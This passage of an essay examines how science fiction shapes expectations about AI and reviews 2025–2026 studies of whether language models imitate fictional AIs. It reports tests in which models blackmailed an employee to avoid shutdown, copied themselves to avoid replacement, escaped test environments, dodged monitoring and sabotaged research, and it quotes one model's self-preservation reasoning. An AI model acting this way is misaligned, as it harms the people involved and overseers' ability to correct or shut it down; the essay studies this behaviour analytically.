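Judging one step at a time doesn't show what audiences pick up from hundreds of hours of film and television. Christopher Noessel, who writes the blog Sci-fi interfaces, tried to find out in a series of posts called *Untold AI* (2018). He began with a workshop in Norway, where a small group listed every on-screen AI they could think of. He then added works from a Wikipedia list and a few tagged AI on IMDb. This gave him about 120 films and shows, including *Metropolis*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and a television version of "Autofac".

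Noessel left out trivial technology, such as the automatic doors in *Star Trek*, and comedies such as *Austin Powers*, although he included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Each film in a franchise has its own entry, so the *Terminator* series has five, and he acknowledges that this creates a bias.

He asked what each work implied people should do about AI now. He explains in *Untold AI* that he went by what an audience could reasonably infer, regardless of what the writer intended. For example, if every AI in a film is evil and no character finds this unusual, the lesson is that AI will be evil. A work could have several lessons. When none on his list fitted, he added a new one, and he ended up with 35.

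He then read manifestos by groups concerned with the future of AI and condensed them into a list of things their writers want done. Finally, he linked each lesson to the concerns it touched on. For example, he linked "AI will seek to subjugate us" to the concerns that an AI's goals should match ours and that it shouldn't do what we don't want.

| Result | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns with a matching lesson on screen | 22 | Giving AI goals that match ours; being able to correct or unplug it |
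| Concerns absent from the screen | 27 | Explaining an AI's decisions; finding ways to evaluate risk; avoiding hype |
| Lessons on screen with no matching concern | 12 | AI will want to become human; AI will learn to value life |

Noessel calls his labelling "more of a craft than a science", and the details support that description. He counts 12 lessons without a matching concern but describes only 11. Some of the links he left out look at least as strong as the ones he made. He treats security against criminals as absent from the screen, although the second most common lesson in his survey is that evil people will use AI for evil. He also treats the idea of building superintelligences that balance one another as absent, although one of his 35 lessons is that multiple AIs will balance each other. He says every AI on screen is reliable, but HAL, in the first film on his list, reports a fault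 that isn't there.

If a second person had made those three links, 25 concerns would have been matched and 24 absent. The survey therefore can't support the claim that films neglect most of what researchers care about. Researchers doing this kind of work usually have two people label the same material separately and report how often they agree.

One person's labels can still support rougher conclusions. Anyone can check that a lesson appears in a film by watching it. Large differences in frequency would probably remain if a second person labelled the films, and these differences matter most for the study of alien goals. AI on screen is often a servant or a tyrant and hardly ever a paperclip maximiser. Of the 35 lessons, the most common is that AI will be a useful servant, and the third most common is that it will try to subjugate us. Films less often teach that AI will pursue its goal in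 ways most people find unreasonable (23rd), resist changes to its goals (25th), interpret instructions in surprising ways (26th) or be truly alien (34th).

Some of Noessel's explanations for the unmatched lessons have held up better than others. He dismissed stories about machines that turn out evil, or want to be human, partly because he expected AI to be mostly what people program it to be, but engineers now train AI systems and find out afterwards how they behave. He also thought that a machine with too human a personality was a joke from comedies, because computer scientists were more worried about machines too alien to care about us. By 2025, some critics of those worries were arguing that the faults of real AI systems are very human.

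### Yu's ranking of predictions

Another way to judge stories is to compare them with what happened. Science fiction has an "abysmal record of making accurate predictions", according to Reactor's *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future* (2026). In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (November 2026), James Yu nevertheless looks for the stories that came closest. He lists 15 features of how AI actually developed and gives each story 0 to 5 points for each one. Five features concern how people build AI, such as training data and human feedback, six concern its abilities, and four concern its use, including the business side.

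Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) comes first. A company's staff spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures, and after the company fails, two former employees struggle to pay for moving the creatures to a new platform. Ken Liu's story "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) is second, followed by novels by Kim Stanley Robinson, Robert Heinlein and William Hertling.

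The best scene may be in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). Mike, a computer that runs much of the Moon, can't tell which jokes are funny. Two people separately grade batches of his jokes so he can work out the rule from examples. Companies now use human ratings to train language models in a similar way. When the two disagree, Mike tends to side with the newer judge, and Yu suspects he may be telling her what she wants to hear.

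Yu's totals are out of 100, and his scores for the three groups are out of 10. They don't count equally. Weights of 40% for building, 35% for abilities and 25% for use reproduce all five of the top totals. The last column shows the totals if each group counted for a third:

| Work | Building | Abilities | Use | Yu's total | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 | 67 |
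| "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 | 60 |
| *Aurora* | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 | 61 |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 | 60 |
| *Avogadro Corp* | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 | 63 |

With equal weights, Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* would rise from fifth to second. Chiang's novella comes first either way, but the order of the others means very little, especially since one person did all the scoring.

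A story can also match real AI by luck. If writers had published 2,000 stories about AI, and each had a one in 400 chance of matching the real thing this well by accident, about five would. Nobody in 1966 could have known that Heinlein's joke-grading was the part to take seriously. A ranking like this also marks down warnings that work, which could include Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a review of a book by the historian Jill Lepore, Kavenna recalls Ray Bradbury's view that the novel made the future it depicts less likely by describing it so vividly.

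None of the 15 features concerns the machine's goals. A writer could reason perfectly about a strange goal and still score close to zero because the story's machine runs on vacuum tubes. Yu's ranking shows that some writers anticipated how people would build and sell AI, but it doesn't show whether any of them were right about its goals. Yu himself is less interested in accuracy than in what life would be like in some future circumstance, which is closer to Dai's idea of insight.

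### Gefter on machines that want things

The journalist Amanda Gefter thinks that frightening stories about AI reveal more about us than about language models. Her April 2026 article in Quanta Magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, begins with one that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. In his telling, GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human to solve it.

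Gefter went back to the transcripts and found that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a person and had given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also prompted it when it lost track of what it was doing. GPT-4 came up with only the excuse about eyesight on its own, and she thinks this was the most likely thing for someone in that position to say. She makes a similar point about reports of a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. In the transcripts she cites, researchers had told it that it must achieve its goal at all costs and that nothing else mattered.

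This valuable correction shows that a real event can turn into fictional evidence. Harari's version keeps the plot but omits the instruction to hire someone, so his audience draws a conclusion that the full account doesn't support.

Gefter then argues that today's systems don't want anything, including to survive. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tells her that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and fall apart if it acts badly. Nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist. A machine that did care would put its survival before the tasks people gave it, and might refuse to go to Mars because of the risk. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds that a person who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first try to gather all the world's resources.

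Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave the best reply when Gefter asked him about it. He said that an agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The clip factory had this reason to guard its off switch. Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to value survival for its own sake, but a machine can resist shutdown without valuing survival in that way. Mitchell's coffee drinker holds back because she cares about other things too, which is also why Thorstad doesn't rob banks.

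Gefter concludes that there is no reason to fear machines that trick or destroy us to avoid shutdown, unless we tell them to. That exception is a big one, because companies want to sell agents that pursue a goal persistently. Mitchell concedes that a system with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role. Six months later, Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, referred to revelations that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. A model can do that without a will to live if its task is easier to finish from outside the test environment.

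### Lepore on the people behind the machines

Jill Lepore argues that the people who are handing government over to machines took their ideas from science fiction, not science, according to Penguin, which publishes her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) in Britain. In an August 2026 interview with Scientific American, *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says that they want to read Heinlein and Asimov and have never read Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. Yu's ranking partly supports her, since Chiang comes first, although Heinlein is only three places behind.

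She borrows her argument about the paperclip maximiser from Chiang. He asked what in our society already pursues a single goal without pity or remorse, and answered that the modern corporation does, since it will drain a wetland or cut down a forest to make its product. On this view, the robot in the story represents the company that builds it, and there is no particular reason to expect real robots to behave this way, except that the people who run such companies program them.

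But that exception is a reason to worry about the robots. If corporations wreck forests for profit, without hating trees, they are a real example of harm from a narrow goal, and nobody has to rely on fiction for one. Corporations also have employees who can refuse orders and courts that can fine them, while a machine built for the same purpose might have neither.

Lepore's interviewer says that she is interested in how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them, a part of the robot story that usually gets skipped. It's a good question to ask about *The Terminator*, though other writers did answer it. In Jones's *Colossus*, the president hands the missiles over to a machine because he thinks it will be calmer than he is, and in "With Folded Hands" people sign up for a free trial of the robots.

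*Orga is not Mecha*, a paper about Kubrick's films, takes the suspicion further by treating the fear of superintelligence as a psychological displacement that lets the AI industry avoid facing its responsibility for environmental damage. That may be true of some people, but a person can believe something for a bad reason and still be right, so the diagnosis can't show whether the argument about off switches is sound.

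### Stories that nothing could refute

The most direct attack is on Yudkowsky himself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is a story. In the chapter that explains why training should produce alien goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and effectively no experiments. Yudkowsky's own 2007 essay supports their complaint. The three reviewers have a stake in the matter, since they founded Mechanize and write that the company's critics say its work will destroy the world.

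Barnett and colleagues mainly object that no behaviour of today's models could count against the theory. If a model is rude or deceitful, this supports the claim that it has alien drives. If it is friendly, Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares answer that engineers trained it to sound friendly. The critics compare the friendly model to a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence.

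The comparison is partly fair. If a kind machine and a pretender would both behave well 99% of the time, nobody can tell them apart by watching them behave well. So friendly behaviour doesn't support the theory, but it doesn't do much to refute it either. In the colleague's case, we have a lifetime's experience of people who bake, almost none of whom are poisoners, but nobody has that sort of experience with machines much more capable than people.

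Barnett and colleagues make a stronger argument about the evidence in the book's online appendix, which lists cases of models that blackmailed people, cheated at coding tasks or flattered users. They point out that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, so it fits human drives better than alien ones. One reader replied that this is less comforting than it sounds. A human who suddenly became superintelligent might be a disaster too, because one person's preferences, probably selfish ones, would override everybody else's.

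Barnett and colleagues also object to a parable in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it wouldn't help if enslaved dragons grew up slowly, because once grown they would look at one another, nod, and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slow childhood would make them safer. Applied to machines, the argument depends on the premises that they will conceal their intentions while they are weak and act together once they are strong. If both are true, slow development wouldn't help, but the two sides disagree about exactly these premises. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which machines, like Microsoft, are strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to win, and people can find and correct their faults.

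Another reader gave the best general reply, that logical arguments count as well as experiments. Some dangers may not appear until machines are very capable, and when researchers do produce one in a laboratory, critics dismiss the set-up as artificial. The reply is right about arguments whose premises people can inspect, but it doesn't justify never making a prediction. A theory about training should have consequences for the systems people train now, and some of those consequences are easy to test. For example, the claim that a machine can learn the wrong goal from a perfectly good reward was only a story until the CoinRun researchers tested it by moving the coin. If their agent had still gone to the coin, the claim would have been less plausible.

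## 2025 and 2026: language models that have read the stories

Language models learn from a very large body of text in pretraining, the first stage of building them. That text includes novels about robots, plot summaries of the *Terminator* films and years of argument about hypothetical AIs that pursue making paperclips above all else. If a model behaves like a machine in fiction, it might be reasoning as that machine did or copying behaviour described in the text. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 tested whether real models behave this way, and some also tried to find out why.

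### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have a utility function, as the paperclip maximiser does, or only a jumble of opinions. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

A jumble of preferences would contain many cycles like the one in Omohundro's example of the three cities. Comparing three outcomes in pairs allows eight patterns of answers, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

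Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, as the expected utility formula requires, and they valued some things as means to others. Suppose one situation leads to a good outcome 70% of the time and another leads to it 20% of the time. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the alternative 0, the situations should be worth 7 and 2. The larger models' choices fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

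A few of the results resemble the stories. Larger models gave lower values to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, as expected from the argument for goal stability, though Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that models actively resist such changes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which hardly anyone would have guessed. Unlike Colossus, though, larger models were also more opposed to gaining power by force.

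These results all come from questions about imaginary outcomes, where the models had to pick one of two answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that many models consistently answer "depends" or "equal preference" about concrete situations when those answers are allowed. A model with no view about parrots might also answer as most people would, and its answers would then look consistent because popular opinion is fairly consistent.

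In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to do the tasks they chose, so their choices had consequences. In one experiment, a model could pick a shorter or longer version of the same job. Models were more likely to pick the shorter version when the job was tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models picked which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like. The estimated chance of a model choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one was only about 14%.

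More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences, although Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found only moderate consistency. They also argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since companies often reward models for doing tedious work. So models seem to acquire goals that nobody intended, as the CoinRun agent did. But a dislike of alphabetical lists and awkward conversations would be familiar to office workers, and none of the models had the kind of single overriding goal that makes the paperclip maximiser dangerous.

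### Pursuing means and keeping goals

Instrumental convergence predicts that models with quite different tasks will avoid shutdown and gather resources. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested this on Qwen3, a family of freely available models, with 76 scenarios that give a model the chance to dodge monitoring, copy itself or avoid being switched off. Each prompt ended with a short instruction either to finish the objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed, or not to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. The versions of Qwen3 that companies would use as assistants proposed or endorsed such behaviour in most scenarios when given the first instruction, and hardly ever when given the second.

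The first addition is close to an instruction to behave this way, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a model would do without such a prompt. It does show that a sentence or two can switch the behaviour on or off, whereas nobody could have stopped the humanoids of Wing IV by adding a sentence to their instructions.

Researchers have also tested whether a model keeps a goal it is given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a fund in a simulated stock market. In one example, the instructions told a model to maximise profits, while emails from staff and investors urged it to care about carbon emissions. All four models drifted from their goal to some degree. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, where 1 is the strongest possible drift. The models drifted much less when they were told to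 ignore emissions completely.

Newer models do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same market and measured drift by where the money was at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money that serves the goal − money that doesn't) / total

A fund with 80 of its 100 million in the right shares has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept its drift at about zero.

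The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its goal. The newer models could see the correct goal in their instructions and GPT-4o-mini's trades in the record. Several continued to drift, including models that had resisted all the pressure when they started from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal across the different versions of the experiment.

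In another test, the researchers changed the instructions halfway through from maximising profits to cutting emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on maximising profits. Menon and colleagues can't tell whether these models noticed the new instructions. The simplest explanation for both this result and the one with the trading record is that the models continued the pattern in the text they were given. An agent that protected its goals, like Gandhi refusing the pill, wouldn't pick up a stranger's bad habits from a trading record.

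### The blackmail scenario

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. It gave models access to the email of a fictional company. A model could learn from the messages that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model, blackmailed him in 96% of trials.

In a summary reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do such things. Anthropic also says it knew of no case outside tests.

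The models' explanations read like textbook instrumental reasoning. One model, whose instructions were to serve American interests, wrote that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so" and concluded that it had to use the affair. The same reasoning would apply to the clip factory. HAL gives much the same reason for locking Dave Bowman out of the ship, and the model has almost certainly read about HAL. A model continuing a story about a scheming computer would also write the scheming thoughts, so the explanation is consistent with both instrumental reasoning and imitation of fiction.

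The scenario looks a lot like fiction. It contains a threat, a secret and a deadline, and a reader who comes across an affair in the second email expects it to matter by the end. *Thought Branches* (2025) sorts models' replies to a shutdown scenario into types that include accepting the shutdown, arguing that the AI is good value for money, impersonating a superior, reporting the employee's misconduct, and blackmail. An agent that wanted to survive might reasonably have tried any of these except acceptance, but blackmail is the one the plot sets up.

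These explanations are compatible, because an actor who plays a schemer still has to work out a scheme. In Gwern Branwen's story, HQU takes its role from an old web page about Clippy and then plans its escape skilfully.

### What Anthropic found when it changed the training

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that Claude behaved so badly because it took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

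They tested this partly by changing the AI's name, in a different scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the instructions gave the AI another name. Its goal and opportunities were the same under every name, so reasoning towards the goal doesn't explain the difference by itself. The model seems to have learned that a character called Claude behaves well, and to have applied this less to other characters. But it still misbehaved quite often when it was called Claude.

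The researchers then tried giving better examples to a base model, which has been through pretraining but hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant. They trained it on 14 million tokens (words and pieces of words) of fiction about AIs that behaved according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should think and act. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After both models had the same brief training in conversation, this one misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one that hadn't been trained on the stories.

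A larger set of texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Science fiction may not account for all of this reduction, because the set also contained many documents describing Claude's constitution and how Claude behaves. A document stating that Claude accepts legitimate decisions to replace it could have an effect without telling a story.

When Kutasov and colleagues mixed about 12,000 stories into their other documents, blackmail and similar behaviour fell to between a third and three-quarters of the rate with those documents alone. If that range applied to the result of 19%, the documents alone would have reduced blackmail to between 25% and 57%. Fiction might therefore account for most of the drop from 65% or only a little of it. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries and staying calm in ordinary difficult conversations, but the researchers don't know whether that mattered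 or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

They mostly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user. In the blackmail scenario, the model works alone with an email account. They think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining when it faced situations its safety training didn't cover. They also considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but more training of that sort made the models behave better.

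The best evidence for this diagnosis is that better safety training worked without any stories:

| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misbehaviour in three tests |
|---|---|
| None beyond its normal training | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 3% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

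The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations the AI never faces a temptation itself. That training also took only 3 million tokens, while the researchers needed about 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI reasons about its values to bring the rate down to about 1%. GPT-4o's sensible answer to Thorstad was weak evidence of how it would act, but this result suggests that training a model to give sensible answers can change how it acts, at least in tests like these.

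Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely fell back on expectations about AIs that it had learned from science fiction, but they didn't remove those stories from the training data to check. The success of training on stories about well-behaved AIs doesn't prove that stories about badly behaved ones caused the problem, since the good stories could have helped either way. The researchers also warn that their tests cover only certain situations, so a model that passes all of them might still misbehave elsewhere.

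### Whether removing the stories would remove the reason

A science fiction writer who commented on an article at Transformer, a publication about AI, thinks it is a mistake to blame fiction at all. The writer argues that AIs behave badly, in stories and in reality, because doing so makes sense from their point of view. A sufficiently intelligent machine, in the writer's view, would work out that power and survival help with almost any plan, even if its makers had filtered every villain from its training data. The writer adds that a machine that knows what people consider good can always work out what is bad by reversing it.

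This reply is strong when the machine really is pursuing a goal. The clip factory calculated, using only arithmetic, that guarding its switch was worth up to 102.4 clips. The OpenAI models that got around controls on their internet access in July 2026 also seem to fit, since few people have written stories about taking bigger and bigger risks to finish a security test. For Claude Opus 4, the reply assumes what it needs to show, which is that the model gave more weight to its goal than to the man it was threatening. That would explain the blackmail, but a model that was only playing a villain would have written the same email.

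An experiment could separate the explanations by varying two things. Researchers would train two equally capable models, one with the usual stories and arguments about power-seeking AI and one without them. They would then put both into scenarios where resisting shutdown would help with the assigned goal, and into equally dramatic ones where it would be useless, perhaps because a successor would pursue the goal just as well. Suppose a model that has a motive to resist, of either kind, does so 60% of the time, and otherwise only 5%:

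| Model and scenario | If models reason towards the goal | If models continue a familiar plot |
|---|---|---|
| Has read the stories, resisting would help | 60% | 60% |
| Has read the stories, resisting is useless | 5% | 60% |
| Hasn't read them, resisting would help | 60% | 5% |
| Hasn't read them, resisting is useless | 5% | 5% |

The blackmail scenario belongs in the first row, where both explanations predict the same thing, so the 96% figure can't settle the argument. If a model resisted only in the first row, its resistance would depend on both the stories and a reason to resist, as HQU's did.

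Training the two models would be expensive. They would have to be large enough to plan well and work out the value of survival for themselves, and companies don't train models of that size twice to answer a question about science fiction.

### Models that grew up with different texts

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran part of this experiment on four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. One was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL, which removed about 9% of the documents. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

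Each model then answered thousands of questions about what it would do as an AI, with one acceptable option and one that would bring it something useful, such as power or survival. For example, it might have to design its successor and choose between making it loyal to its makers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table gives the share of bad choices:

| What the model read | Questions on situations in the artificial documents | Other questions | First set again, after training as an assistant |
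|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

These results are good evidence that text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will behave. They come from outside Anthropic, and the researchers controlled what each model was trained on from the start. Adding good examples also helped far more than removing bad ones, including on questions about situations the documents hadn't covered.

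The bad examples did less harm than people worried about science fiction might expect. They raised the rate by only six points on the first set of questions and not at all on the second. After both models were trained as assistants, the one pretrained on the bad examples chose better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a clear concept of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rate after assistant training was 42% or 43%, compared with 34% for ordinary text.

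The study can't show how much of this is due to fiction, because the filter removed research papers and news along with novels, and the artificial documents included lecture notes and textbook chapters as well as passages of science fiction. In a separate test, Tice and colleagues used fiction alone, adding old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. They describe the results of this and a similar attempt as negative, since the stories were much less effective than the targeted documents.

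This seems to conflict with Anthropic's success with stories, but Anthropic's stories were quite different. They were about AIs following its constitution, and often narrated the reasons for each decision. An AI that keeps Huck company on a raft doesn't have to decide whether to accept being switched off, and most of the text is about the river and the other characters. Tice and colleagues also suggest that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from a story about a raft to a situation in a data centre.

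The size of the models also limits what the study can show about the science fiction writer's reply. The models answered with a single letter and couldn't reason first, so a model that might have worked out the value of survival in writing had no chance to. After filtering, the models still made bad choices 31% of the time. Some of these may be guesses rather than the result of reasoning, since a model that guessed every answer would make bad choices 50% of the time.

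*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) raises a problem that could appear later. Most of what a model reads about AI assistants is about chatbots that behave well, but most discussion of superintelligence is about disaster. A future model that thought of itself as a superintelligence might base its behaviour on the discussion of disaster, and the text about well-behaved chatbots might then not help much.

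### Learning from human characters

Filtering out stories about AI would still leave stories about people. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on thousands of short stories with no AIs in them. In just 100 of the 6,000 stories in one set, a helpful character gives good advice until somebody insults them, then stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. The conversations covered topics such as medicine and home safety, in situations that weren't in the stories. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

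The models also picked up preferences that no character had stated. In another set of stories, characters helped competently with spreadsheets, but their fingers paused or their posture sagged. After these stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone only 16% of the time, compared with 66% after stories in which the characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. It had inferred an attitude from body language and acted on it, rather than just repeating phrases.

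Models don't copy all characters equally. The researchers wrote stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while rude, unhelpful characters started talking about crows. They also swapped the animals, in case bees were easier to learn. The trained model took up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the unhelpful characters' habit about 10% of the time. When told to be dismissive, it switched to the unhelpful characters' habit, so it had learned both and used the one that fit its current role.

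This fits the effect of the name Claude, since a model that is playing somebody else may draw on different characters. It also suggests that villains who resemble an assistant have the most influence. HAL is polite and helpful before it starts killing people, so it should be a worse influence than Skynet, which never helps anyone. This is a guess, because *Story Imprinting* used only stories with human characters, and it trained finished models on a few thousand of them instead of adding them to the pretraining data. But a model could certainly have learned about blackmail from detective novels that have no computers in them.

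### Testing a model on the stories' own dilemmas

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, used the stories to test a model. They asked Google's Gemini to recall important decisions made by a robot or AI in 824 works, including films, novels and some non-fiction. For each decision, Gemini described the situation, what the robot or AI chose and some alternatives, which gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Gemini worked from memory, so some details are wrong. For example, it wrote that Skynet attacks in *The Terminator* to save the planet, when in the film it attacks to protect itself.

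Gemini also wrote more than 13,000 rules that would have prevented the bad decisions. To combine them into a constitution, it went through them one at a time and rejected any that had ethical problems or overlapped with a more important rule. It could then revise each rule repeatedly, listing what might go wrong and rewriting the rule to address it. For example, a rule based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* allowed robots to use violence against humans in immediate self-defence. Gemini identified this as a loophole and rewrote the rule to forbid self-defence that put any human at risk, much as Asimov had ranked his First Law above his Third.

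Three people judged which answers to 51 of the questions were desirable, and the researchers kept the 189 answers on which all three agreed. They compared these judgements with the decisions in the stories and with Gemini's own verdicts. They also repeated the test after telling Gemini to swap good and bad:

| Source of the verdicts | Agreement with the human judges | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|
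| Decisions in the stories | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Gemini with no rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws, revised once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules from fiction, revised ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The comparison with the stories is less impressive than it looks, because writers choose the moments when machines go wrong, and this makes it easier for real models to do better than fictional machines. The improvement from adding rules is also hard to measure, because with rules Gemini had to decide whether an answer broke them, which is easier than deciding whether it was desirable.

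Asimov's laws do surprisingly well, given that in his stories they get Speedy stuck and destroy Herbie. They easily settle whether HAL should open the door for Bowman. Their faults appear in harder cases, such as whether to fetch tea when there is a tiny risk of a scald, and the researchers had left out the answers on which people disagreed.

Sermanet and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the paperclip question. Gemini rejected the idea of turning people into paperclips, even when they altered the scenario to try to persuade it. They argue that a machine with broad intelligence will naturally have common sense, so one that misunderstands its orders badly enough to do that is unlikely to become broadly powerful. They see this as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis.

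But Bostrom's machine could understand what people want and still pursue a different goal. The researchers' own test gives a small example. When they told Gemini to swap good and bad, its agreement with the judges fell from 79.4% to 23.3%. Gemini still had the same information about what people want, but used it to give mostly the opposite answers.
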